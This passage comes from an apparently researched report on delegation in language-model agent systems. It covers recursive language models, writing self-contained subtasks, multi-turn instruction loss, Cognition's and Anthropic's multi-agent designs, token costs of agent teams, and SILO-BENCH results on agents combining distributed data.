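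The median RLM run cost less than the median run with the text in the prompt, but the average was higher because a few runs went on for a very long time. On BrowseComp-Plus the standard deviation was $1.22, more than the average cost. Reading all the documents once with the cheaper GPT-5-mini would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, so the average run must have left much of the text unopened. Qwen3-Coder, by contrast, made thousands of calls for simple tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

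### Do the calls to other models help?

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compares the same system with and without calls to other models. With GPT-5, the version without calls did better on the code questions (65.2 against 59.5) and on BrowseComp-Plus (89.7 against 86.0), and slightly worse on OOLONG (50.5 against 53.0). With Qwen3-Coder, the calls helped on all three, but most of the gain came from moving the text out of the prompt. On the code questions, that alone raised the score from 20.0 to 53.8, and the calls added another 6 points, which is only three of the 50 questions.

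For texts shorter than 131,000 tokens, the RLM often did worse than the plain model. It was also less useful for questions about documents and past conversations, which depend more on understanding the whole text than on finding something in it. Alizadeh and colleagues did better by running eight attempts in parallel and choosing among them based on how often they agreed, the model's reported confidence, and the length of its reasoning. This took no more time than a single RLM run but must have used many more tokens. They didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, where calls to other models had made the largest difference.

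Some other evidence in favour of RLMs is weaker than it looks. Wang reported that one level of calls raised DeepSeek's score on OOLONG from 0 to 42.1, but the model had scored 0 because it found the answers and then put them in long explanations that the scoring program couldn't read. *Context Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B with a context of only 32,000 tokens and no special training, and found that summaries did better than an RLM on BrowseComp-Plus. The best method in that test let the model edit its own context and scored 59.4%, about 6 points more than summaries.

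Calls may help more when each one starts a full agent with its own files and tools. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) reports a score of 81.4% for such a system on 199 OOLONG questions, compared with 71.8% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, both using GPT-5.

The newest results suggest that how well a model delegates depends partly on its training. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on eight sets of long tasks. It averaged 30.5 with the text in the prompt, 36.5 with the text in a variable, and 46.1 when it could also call other models. The older Qwen3-30B did worse as an RLM (15.3) than with the text in the prompt (22.6).

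Even Qwen3.8-27B called another model in only 43% of its runs, and a third of its runs reached the limit of 40 turns. After training on about 8,000 example runs, it did so in 97% of runs, and only 1% reached the limit. The top-level model read 44,000 tokens per task instead of 263,000, and the average score rose to 58.5. Some of this gain probably comes from practice on similar problems, because Claude Opus 5.5 designed the training tasks after seeing other examples from the same eight sets.

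They also gave the trained model four tasks in a row, each unlocking the next. It solved all four 55.2% of the time when it worked in one session, and 47.2% of the time when it was told to solve one task and then hand the rest to a fresh copy of the system. After practising that handoff on examples, it solved all four 77.5% of the time.

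## Why is it hard to write a subtask that stands on its own?

The person or agent who splits a task, here called the parent, knows the task well by the time of delegating a piece, but the worker has only the parent's message. That message may leave out the purpose of the piece, the meaning of its terms, what others have already tried, what counts as finished, or decisions that the result has to fit. Writing a good handoff also seems to be a skill of its own, since Qwen3.8-27B handed work over much more successfully after practising.

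### A question about buses

Suppose a city with cold winters wants to replace its diesel buses, and the parent has to find out whether electric ones can serve the longest route. She asks a worker:

> How far can an electric bus go on one charge?

He finds a manufacturer's page and replies "up to 250 miles". The route is 160 miles a day, so she reports that electric buses will do. But heating a bus in January drains the battery, and the same bus might manage only 130 miles on a cold day. (These numbers are made up.) He answered the question he received, and neither of them has any reason to suspect a mistake. This version would have served her better:

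> A city in a cold climate is deciding whether electric buses can replace diesel ones on its longest route, where each bus covers 160 miles a day. The buses will charge only overnight, at the depot. Find how many miles a 40-foot electric bus covers on one charge at 15 degrees Fahrenheit with the heating on. Use measurements from transit agencies, because we already have the manufacturers' figures. Report at least three, with the temperature and source of each.

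| Missing from the short question | What the worker assumed | What the long version adds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The asker wants a general idea | A 160-mile route in a cold city |
| Meaning of terms | "How far" means the advertised range | A 40-foot bus at 15 °F with the heating on |
| What others have tried | Nothing, so a manufacturer's page is a good start | The parent already has those figures |
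| What counts as finished | One number | Three measurements with temperatures and sources |
| Decisions already made | None that matter | No charging during the day |

The question has grown from 10 words to 79, and from 45 characters to about 460. It no longer fits within the 400 characters Ought suggested as the limit for a workspace. At 40 words a minute, it takes two minutes to type, longer than the 90 seconds most Mosaic participants had for everything. Typing five such subquestions takes ten minutes, plus the time to work out what to put in them.

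Even the long version has a gap, because what a worker needs to be told depends partly on what he will find. Some electric buses heat the cabin with a small diesel burner to spare the battery, and the instructions don't say whether to count these buses. The city may want no diesel at all, or it may not care. The parent could have settled this in half a sentence if she had known about the burners, but she is asking because she doesn't know much about electric buses.

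She can also leave things out because she knows them too well. After a week on the project, "range" means winter range to her, and she no longer notices that the word has another meaning. Writing down everything she knows would avoid that, but the worker would have to read it all and might start answering her question about the city instead of his own about the bus.

Colleagues in an office fix such gaps by asking, but in Ought's experiments the person who wrote the question might already have left, and a subagent in Claude Code normally sends back only its final summary. The worker can still limit the damage by stating his assumptions. If he had replied "up to 250 miles in mild weather, according to the manufacturer", she would probably have noticed the problem.

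### What Relay and Mosaic players learned

In their ten minutes, Relay players also had to write for a stranger who knew nothing about their work. Ought listed three habits that seemed to help. Players spent part of their turn tidying the notes and restating the problem in simpler terms for the next player. They wrote tests for parts of the program. They kept a list of tasks, marking which were good next steps and which were still too vague to start on. Ought didn't think it had learned anything substantial yet about which strategies work best.

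A test is especially useful because it replaces an explanation of what counts as finished. If a function has to return 5 for one input and 12 for another, whoever takes over the work can check it without knowing what the function is for. But the test's writer has to think of the right cases, and the test doesn't check any they forgot.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and in a few cases needing the entire ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. The same player made the most progress when the notes listed a specific job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that job without seeing the rest of the puzzle, because "prime" means the same thing to everybody. Finding a bug was much harder to hand over, because the player had to understand both the problem and the code.

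Mosaic's unsettled norms also made its subquestions harder to write. Without an agreed rule on unused time, the parent couldn't tell whether a short answer with time left over meant the question was easy or the worker had given up. She could have put a rule in each subquestion, but repeating a fifteen-word rule in 40 to 80 workspaces adds 600 to 1,200 words for one reading question. A norm that everyone already knows doesn't have to be written into each subquestion. The standing instruction files that Claude Code gives most subagents do a similar job, although each subagent still has to read them.

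### The same instructions, whole and in pieces

A language model that receives an incomplete instruction tends to fill the gap with a guess, as the bus worker did. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by cutting 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces, which they call shards. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The next three mention his sister, the 20 an hour and the target of 60, and only the last mentions melting. Someone who answers before the last shard will say three hours, but the right answer is five because 8 snowballs melt every hour.

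The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing Python code, querying databases and summarizing sets of about twenty documents. In the main condition, a small model simulated the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so the model could try more than once. In two comparison conditions, it got either the original instruction or a bulleted list of all the shards in a single message. Running everything ten times with 15 models produced more than 200,000 conversations.

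Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the shards in a single bulleted list, but scored 39% lower on average when the shards arrived one at a time. The shards therefore contained nearly everything the models needed, and the awkward wording did little harm except to the smallest models. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two shards made conversations much less reliable, and splitting it into eight made little further difference.

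The models' best runs scored only 16% lower, so they could still do the tasks. But the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed complete solutions too early, made assumptions about missing information, and then relied on their earlier answers even when new information should have changed them.

They also tried a version in which the user restated every shard in a final message, and another in which each message repeated all the earlier ones. The scores are averages over four of the tasks.

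| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All shards in one list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One shard at a time | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One at a time, then all repeated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One at a time, each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Repeating the entire instruction in the last message recovered only about half the loss. The rest must come from the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts, which were still in its context. This suggests that when a subagent gets a vague task and returns a wrong answer, starting a new subagent with better instructions may work better than correcting the old one.

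The experiment doesn't test delegation directly. A subagent with a vague task often gets no second message, so it is stuck with its initial guess. Laban and colleagues also deliberately didn't warn the models that more information was coming, because they wanted to see what models do by default. An orchestrator could easily tell its subagents to report missing information instead of guessing.

Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

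Wording matters more when a search system has to act on the request. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that need several linked facts, split each into pieces, and gave the pieces to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, over several turns. Without search, scores fell by 17%. With search, they fell by 16.3% when the system searched using only the user's latest message, and by 11.7% when it used all the user's messages so far. For retrieval methods that work directly on the text of the query, much of the loss came from rewording the question, even before it was spread over several turns.

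But more history didn't always help. BM25, which matches keywords, lost 6.5 points when given all the messages and 3.6 when given only the latest, perhaps because older messages added words that matched irrelevant documents. HippoRAG2, the best method on complete questions, lost the most when questions came in pieces.

Training may remove much of the problem. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait until they had all the information, then answer as if it had come in one message. It describes this kind of failure as "largely closeable". Its test only adds information and never retracts any, so the result doesn't cover a parent agent that changes its instructions partway through.

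### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* in June 2025. The essay's first principle, according to a set of notes on it titled *Cognition / Devin*, is that agents should share their full traces, the complete records of what they have read, asked and done. A subagent that gets only a summary or a single message doesn't know which decisions came before, so it misreads its task.

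*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025) recounts Yan's example of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent builds the background and pipes, and another makes the bird. The first might produce something that looks like a Mario game, while the second draws a bird from a different game. Sending both subagents the user's original request would help in this simple case. But in real work, the request is a long conversation, and the agent has also read files and received answers to its questions along the way.

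Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions. A subagent that draws its pipes as chunky pixels has chosen a style for the whole game, though nobody asked it to and it may never mention the choice. This problem is harder than the one with the buses, where the parent had decided on overnight charging and could have written it down. Nobody can write down a decision that another worker is making at the same moment, so even subagents with the full history can produce parts that don't fit together. Yan therefore recommended letting agents work one after another, each with the complete record of the previous one's work.

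He gave a smaller example from code editors in which a strong model describes a change in words and a weaker, faster model makes it. When these editors damage a file, he said, the strong model has often left out a detail or been too vague. Important information can be lost this way even when both models are working on the same few lines of code.

Giving every subagent the full history brings back the token use that splitting the work was supposed to avoid. If an agent with 100,000 tokens of history starts five subagents this way, they read 500,000 tokens in total before doing any work. Five messages as long as the second bus question would total about 530 tokens. Reusing text that the system has already processed, as a fork in Claude Code does, lowers the price, but the history still takes up room in every context window.

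Yan accepted this. Agents that work in sequence overflow their context on long tasks, so Cognition trained a model to pick out the parts of the earlier work that the next agent needs. That model has the same problem as the parent with her bus question, since it has to select what matters before anyone knows what the next agent will run into.

The strength of the argument depends on how many of a task's decisions are connected. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that most economically relevant tasks split into parts that need little shared context. Yan himself made an exception for subagents that only read, such as those that search a project's files and report back. They change nothing, so they can't commit other agents to a style, though their reports may contradict each other.

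He also saw planning as a way to avoid repeated summaries. If an agent settles the structure before the work starts, all the agents can follow the same written decisions. A plan that fixed the art style and the size of the bird would have prevented the mismatch in Flappy Bird. It would also have taken longer to write than "make the bird", and could have covered only the conflicts its writer anticipated.

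### What Cognition has said since

Cognition now sells a version of what Yan warned against. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) announced that one Devin can split a large job among others that work in parallel on separate virtual machines. Each starts with a "clean slate", because an agent that handles too much in one session accumulates context and loses focus. The coordinating Devin can message the others while they work. Afterwards it can read their full traces to see where they got stuck and split the next job better, so the full record is still passed on, but from the workers to the coordinator.

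The suggested uses are mostly jobs in which the pieces hardly affect each other, such as checking every page of an application in a new colour scheme. For replacing one set of icons with another, Cognition advises writing a reusable instruction and then starting a Devin for each piece. Reuse also makes it practical to write the instruction carefully, because an hour spent getting it right works out to a little over a minute per piece if fifty workers use it.

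In April, Cognition (2026) wrote that the landscape had changed since Yan's essay and that it had built into Devin "a few specific flows" that use several agents. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes the accompanying article. Cognition still wants agents to share as much context as possible and thinks parallel workers make conflicting choices. Its rule is now that only one agent at a time should write code, while others advise.

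One of these arrangements goes against Yan's first principle. After Devin writes a change, a second agent reviews it without seeing the user's instructions or anything the first agent did. It finds two bugs per change on average, and Cognition classes 58% of them as severe. Cognition says the reviewer isn't distracted by hours of accumulated history and questions things the first agent accepted because the user had asked for them. The reviewer can work without the background because the code is all it has to review. But it can't tell which oddities the user wanted, so the first agent, which has the user's instructions, has to filter its findings.

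In the other arrangement, a fast, cheap model does the work and asks a stronger one for help with difficult parts. The cheap model often can't identify what it is missing, so it is bad at choosing what to ask. Cognition found that sending the stronger model the entire context with a broad question, such as "what should I do?", works fairly well. If the cheap model has overlooked an important file, the stronger model should tell it to read that file and ask again. Even so, Cognition's SWE-1.5 model wasn't good enough at recognizing when to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, is better but still not as good as the company wants.

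Yan remains cautious about letting agents coordinate among themselves. In Latent Space's podcast episode *The Age of Async Agents*, he says that Cognition let its Devins message each other freely and that the result was chaotic. He says the most practical setup is still one Devin that divides the work into fairly isolated pieces. He is more hopeful than he was in 2025 because Devin now sometimes tells him he is wrong, and two agents that have seen different information need to be able to do the same with each other.

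## Where do the extra tokens go in a team of language-model agents?

Yan wanted every subagent to have the full record of what the others had done. That record uses more tokens than its length suggests, because a model rereads its context at every call. If the record is part of an agent's instructions and the agent takes twenty steps, the model reads it twenty times.

Each agent in a team reads the shared context separately, so n agents sharing a context of L tokens read n × L tokens in every round, plus whatever is private to each of them. If the agents also write to each other, each new agent adds both a reader and messages for all the others to read. L then grows with n, so n × L grows with the square of n.

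### Five agents, four rounds

In an example with made-up numbers, a team of five agents works for four rounds. Each agent has 2,000 tokens of instructions, and all five work from the same 10,000 tokens of history, such as the user's request and the documents collected so far. In each round, every agent writes 1,000 tokens of new work, which stays in its own context, and a 500-token message, which goes into every agent's context for the remaining rounds.

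| | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading instructions | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| Reading the shared history | 200,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Reading messages | 75,000 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Rereading their own earlier work | 30,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Writing messages | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Writing new work | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 375,000 | 900,000 | 2,400,000 |

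Five agents use 375,000 tokens to produce 20,000 tokens of new work, and more than half of the total comes from reading the same 10,000 tokens of history twenty times. Doubling the number of agents doubles every part of the total except the messages they read, which quadruple. The total for n agents is 60,000n + 3,000n<sup>2</sup> tokens. Messages make up a fifth of the total for five agents and half for twenty.

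An orchestrator keeps the tokens spent reading messages from growing with the square of the number of agents. If the twenty agents report only to the orchestrator, their messages have one reader instead of twenty, and the tokens spent reading them fall from 1.2 million to 60,000. But the orchestrator's context still gets longer with each added worker.

### What caching changes

Caching, the reuse of text that a provider has already processed, lowers the price when a later prompt begins with the same text, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the agents read. In the five-agent example, the agents read 345,000 tokens, of which only 112,500 are new to the agent reading them. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the rest, the reading costs as much as about 136,000 tokens at full price.

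The discount depends on how the software arranges the prompt. A match has to start at the first token, so if each agent's prompt opens with its own instructions, the five agents can't reuse each other's copy of the shared history. If the software shortens or rewrites an agent's history, it also loses the discount on everything after the change. A method that cuts token use by 30% may therefore cut the bill by much less.

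### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the most widely quoted figures for a working team of agents, the system behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent analyses the user's question, makes a plan, and saves it outside its context, because the software truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, which search, assess the results, search again, and report back. The lead agent either writes the answer or starts more subagents. Finally, a separate agent goes through the documents and the finished report to add citations.

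On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found the answer, while the single agent searched for one thing at a time and failed. Anthropic published only the relative gain, so the scores could have risen from 20 to 38 or from 50 to 95.

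The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. These averages suggest that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, but the comparison is rough because they come from different tasks, and people may well save their harder questions for the team. Coleman (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers*, reports a later Anthropic estimate that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic attributed the difference to duplicated context, coordination messages, and summaries written for handoffs.

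Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls, and the choice of model together explained 95%. The 90.2% gain therefore combines the effects of splitting the work and using more tokens, and only a comparison with equal token budgets can separate them. Switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 also improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

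Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system wasted many tokens. Agents started 50 subagents for simple questions, kept searching for sources that didn't exist, and distracted each other with constant updates. They were bad at judging how much effort a question deserved, so Anthropic added rules for this to the prompt.

| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Find a simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
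| Compare things directly | 2 to 4 subagents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents with clearly divided responsibilities | No figure |

A direct comparison can therefore take 20 to 60 tool calls. The prompt that Willison quotes also tells the lead agent to do quick planning itself, typically start three subagents at once, and leave long series of searches to them.

### Three subagents and one chip shortage

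Vague instructions also wasted tokens. At first, Anthropic let the lead agent delegate with short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025, because the instruction didn't specify who should do what.

A duplicated search uses many tokens because the subagent rereads its results at every later step. If a subagent makes 15 calls and each of its searches returns 2,000 tokens, it reads about 210,000 tokens of search results over the whole job. Adding 300 tokens of clearer instructions would add 4,500 tokens over the same 15 calls. The clearer instructions would therefore save tokens overall even if they prevented duplication only once in every 40 jobs.

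To fix this, Anthropic taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear task boundaries. Most of these supply the kinds of information missing from the question about electric buses, but boundaries matter only when several workers start at once. Teaching slides from UT Austin contrast a request to research subagents and "be thorough" with one that asks for measured costs of agent teams. The second request allows only official Anthropic sources, asks for at most five claims with a supporting passage for each, and tells the subagent to stop at three sources. It is longer, but the source limit caps what the subagent reads, and the claim limit caps what the lead agent gets back.

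Running three to five subagents in parallel, each using at least three tools at once, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90% but did not save tokens. The lead agent waits for a whole group of subagents to finish before it continues, so one slow search can delay the whole system. It also can't redirect a subagent partway through, even if another has already found the answer.

Anthropic also recommends letting subagents save large results, such as code or reports, to files and return only a short reference, much like Ought's pointers.

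### Counting tokens by stage

Anthropic's figures are totals. *Tokenomics* (Salim and Khatoonabadi, 2026) looked at where the tokens went within each run of ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company with agents as programmers, reviewers and testers. Using GPT-5 for every agent, ChatDev wrote 30 programs, from a Fibonacci number generator to a chess game.

| Stage | Share of all tokens | Share of the stage spent on reading |
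|---|---|---|
| Design | 2.4% | 60% |
| Writing the code | 8.6% | 7% |
| Finishing incomplete code | 5.4% | 48% |
| Code review | 59.4% | 51% |
| Testing | 4.1% | 61% |
| Documentation | 20.1% | 80% |

The agents decided which stages each program needed. Only 6 of the 30 programs went through the stage for finishing incomplete code, which took 26.8% of the tokens in those runs. Testing was used for 12 programs and took 10.3% of the tokens in those runs. The table averages each stage's share over all 30 programs, including those that skipped it.

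Writing the program took less than a tenth of the tokens, and reviewing it took most of the rest. Overall, 53.9% of the tokens were input, 24.4% were output and 21.6% were reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Salim and Khatoonabadi attribute the review stage's heavy token use to its format, a conversation in which a programmer and a reviewer keep passing the full code back and forth. They call this repeated reading a "communication tax". The term comes from *AgentTaxo* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which sorted agents into planners, reasoners and verifiers and found that much of the duplication came from verifiers rereading what reasoners had written.

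But not all of this reading is waste. A verifier can't check an answer without reading it, and a single agent would also reread its own code to find bugs. Salim and Khatoonabadi didn't run a single agent for comparison or measure whether the long reviews made the programs better, so the 59.4% shows where ChatDev uses its tokens but not how many it could save. The split between reading and writing also depends on the task. Writing made up almost half of ChatDev's tokens, compared with 8% for the five agents in the example above, probably because small programs leave little to reread.

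### How much of the reading is redundant?

Dubey (2026) reports in *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* that in working systems where five agents review code, one run uses 42,000 to 71,000 tokens, and 29 to 38% of them are context sent to agents that don't act on it. That is roughly 12,000 to 27,000 wasted tokens per run.

These figures appear in the paper's introduction with no source and no explanation of how anyone decided that an agent had not acted on something. This is difficult to judge, because a reviewer that reads a file and finds nothing wrong has used the file, even if its report never mentions it.

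Dubey's system works out which agents depend on which, lets them take turns in that order, and gives the waiting agents a summary about an eighth as long as the full context. In Dubey's own experiments on four sets of tasks, it used 21 to 35% fewer tokens than a system that gave every agent the full context, and scored 1.3 to 2.7 points lower. In open-ended work, where nobody knows the order in advance, it used only 14 to 19% fewer tokens.

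The comparison somewhat overstates the method's savings because the baseline calls every agent in every round, even those with nothing to do. A pipeline that already calls its agents one after another would save less. The theoretical part of the paper also contains a serious error. Dubey says the chance that an agent starts before its input is ready is at most 0.003, but his own numbers give 1 − 0.797 = 0.203.

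Researchers can also estimate redundancy by removing text and checking whether the answers get worse. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) lists several attempts.

One system filtered out inefficient steps while the agents were running and saved about 29.5% of the tokens without hurting performance. Another had debating agents share only new points and saved up to 94.5% with little loss of accuracy. The second figure is a best case, and debates are especially repetitive because every agent reads every other agent's argument. The 29.5% is close to Dubey's range, but it measures only what one method removed, so the actual redundancy could be higher.

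### Small agents with short contexts

A team can make more calls than a single agent without using more tokens or time. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a team from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator could call on three subagents, which searched the web, ran Python code and read files. Single agents, using models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, had direct access to the same tools.

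The times in the table are averages over five tests. The scores are for one of these tests, GAIA, a set of practical questions that often require several tools. "With reasoning" means that the single agent, or the team's orchestrator, wrote out its thinking before acting.

| Set-up | Seconds, no reasoning | GAIA, no reasoning | Seconds, with reasoning | GAIA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
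| Team, 8B | 7.9 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 23.0 |
| Single agent, 8B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| Single agent, 32B | 32.9 | 20.6 | 34.3 | 23.0 |

The team was fast without reasoning but got fewer GAIA questions right than either single agent. With reasoning, it matched the larger model in a quarter of the time.

The single agent's prompt grows at each step because it contains the question and every earlier reply and tool result, so its total prompt tokens grow with the square of the number of steps. The team's orchestrator gets a new prompt at each step, with the question, its initial plan, and a short record of the tool, goal and result of each finished step. A subagent gets a short task and replies once. The team used 9,100 to 11,700 tokens per question, regardless of which of its agents reasoned. The 8B single agent used 10,100 without reasoning and 19,500 with it.

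Reasoning by the orchestrator added little time because planning ahead cut the average number of tool calls from 2.7 to 1.1. When the subagents reasoned instead, the orchestrator called them about as often as before, and each question took 6.1 seconds longer.

Token use can't explain the whole difference in speed. Without reasoning, the 8B single agent used about as many tokens as the team but took almost three times as long. Nearly all of that gap comes from GAIA and MuSiQue (a test of questions that link several facts), which both depend heavily on web searches. Żywot and colleagues didn't separate time spent waiting for tools from time spent running the model.

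The study also changed two things at once, because the single agent had neither subagents nor the short record of finished steps. The five-agent example suggests that the record may matter more. One agent doing the same twenty steps would reread 190,000 tokens of its own work and use 450,000 tokens in total, while the team would reread 30,000 and use 375,000. But if the single agent replaced each finished step with a 100-token record, its total would fall to about 281,000, well below the team's.

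Short records can also leave out something the agent needs. When Żywot and colleagues removed the record from their team, its score on competition mathematics fell from 55.0 to 36.7, but its score on MuSiQue rose from 14.0 to 18.0. The gain on MuSiQue is only eight questions out of 200, but one would expect a gain if brief results sometimes drop the name or date that the next search depends on.

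## Why do agents that can talk to each other still fail to combine what they know?

In several experiments from 2026, teams of agents did much worse than a single agent that had all the information, even though they could send more messages to fill in missing facts. In many of the failures, the fact an agent needed was already in the messages.

### Counting the channels

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 channels if every agent can talk to every other, and n − 1 if the rest talk only to one hub agent, such as an orchestrator. With 50 agents, that is 1,225 channels versus 49.

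Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, which came out late and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that people and months are interchangeable only when the workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. Each new programmer needs training, so the training effort grows in proportion to the size of the team. If a job has n parts and each must be coordinated with every other, the coordination effort grows as n(n − 1)/2, and it can cancel everything gained by dividing the work.

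Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a job takes one person 100 hours and divides evenly, but each pair of people with a channel between them has to talk for an hour.

| People | Channels among equals | Channels through a hub | Hours until finished | Total labour among equals | Total labour through a hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 102 | 102 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 | 19 | 190 | 118 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 | 24 | 480 | 138 |
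| 50 | 1,225 | 49 | 51 | 2,550 | 198 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 | 100 | 10,000 | 298 |

A team of ten finishes soonest, a team of fifty takes as long as a team of two, and a team of a hundred takes as long as one person. Routing all communication through one person removes nearly all the extra labour, but the team doesn't finish any sooner, because in a team of fifty that person still has to hold 49 conversations.

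Hiring late in a project makes this worse. *The Mythical Man-Month* describes three people who are given four months to do a twelve-person-month job and fall a month behind. Their manager adds two more people. If one of the original three spends a month training them, the trainer and the two new people spend three person-months on work that wasn't in the plan, and the product is as late as if nobody had joined. Brooks recommended that one person, or very few, create the design and everyone else build to it. Cognition's rule that only one agent at a time should write code is similar.

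Language-model agents can read faster than Brooks's programmers and send one message to the whole team at once. Fifty agents therefore don't need 1,225 pairwise conversations, but each still has to make sense of what the other 49 wrote.

### A hundred agents, each with a piece of the data

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents combine what they know. Programs generated random data for 30 tasks and gave each agent an equal share. The agents then communicated by direct messages, by broadcasts to everyone, or through shared files. The tasks have three levels, according to how much the agents have to exchange. For example, two auditors with separate piles of invoices need to exchange less to find the total than to find out whether any invoice appears in both piles.

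| Level | What the agents have to exchange | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | One partial result from each agent | Find the largest number |
| II | Mostly results from neighbouring agents | Compute running totals along a list |
| III | Potentially anything, between any two agents | Sort a list |

The 1,620 runs covered teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 members and three open models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B). On average, DeepSeek's teams succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS's 16.9% and Qwen's 8.2%.

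Some tasks are hard even for an agent that sees everything, so Liu and colleagues also gave the entire input to a single agent. They define the relative coordination cost as

1 − (team's success rate) / (single agent's success rate)

The table lists GPT-OSS-120B's success rate as a single agent, its success rate as a team, and the loss from using a team, in that order. If the single agent succeeds 96.7% of the time and the team 82.0%, the loss is 15%.

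| Agents | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7, 82.0 (15%) | 90.0, 62.0 (31%) | 80.0, 41.0 (49%) |
| 5 | 93.3, 65.0 (30%) | 70.0, 47.0 (33%) | 73.3, 22.0 (70%) |
| 10 | 76.7, 51.3 (33%) | 73.3, 22.0 (70%) | 60.0, 9.0 (85%) |
| 20 | 63.3, 48.0 (24%) | 36.7, 14.0 (62%) | 43.3, 7.0 (84%) |
| 50 | 33.3, 18.0 (46%) | 30.0, 6.0 (80%) | 26.7, 0.0 (100%) |
| 100 | 20.0, 10.0 (50%) | 13.3, 5.0 (62%) | 10.0, 0.0 (100%) |

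The relative loss in success rate from splitting the work rises with the level at every team size, and it tends to rise with the number of agents, though not steadily. The single agent also does worse further down the table, because each agent's share stays the same size, so the whole input grows with the team. With a hundred agents' worth of data, the single agent succeeds only 10 to 20% of the time. A 100% loss at that size means a drop of ten percentage points, from 10% to zero, while the 49% loss for two agents on Level III is a drop of 39 points.

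The exact figures are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues report an average of 34.4% for GPT-OSS in teams of two in their overall results, but the three rates in the table average 61.7%. If the lower figure is correct, two agents would lose about 61% of the single agent's performance instead of 31%.

### What went wrong in the logs

The agents were good at working out whom to talk to. A team of 20 looking for the largest number sent nearly all its messages to one agent, although nobody had appointed a leader. Agents wrote mainly to their neighbours when computing running totals, and nearly everyone wrote to everyone when sorting.

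The number of messages didn't grow as fast as the number of channels, however. Based on the message densities that Liu and colleagues report for DeepSeek, each agent sent about 3 messages in a team of two, 11 in a team of ten, and 12 to 14 in teams of 20, 50 and 100. In a team of 100, an agent on a Level III task may need something from all 99 others. Having a leader didn't solve this, and it made results on Level III tasks worse because the leader had to process everybody's data.

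Liu and colleagues conclude that agents gather enough information but can't combine it. They cite a partial score, which gives credit for answers close to the right one. On Level I, DeepSeek's partial score was 88.0 and its success rate was 62.0. But this score measures the answers, not what the agents had received, so a team that had all the data could score the same as one that was missing a little. On Level III, the partial score was only 27.9. The logs are better evidence. Liu and colleagues sorted about 300 runs, 153 of them successful, and a run could show more than one failure.

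| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent answered before hearing from enough others | 112 | One of 100 agents had contacted 28 of them and answered 208 instead of 114 |
| The agents finished with different answers | 90 | A team of 100 gave 12 different checksums, with 86 agents agreeing on one |
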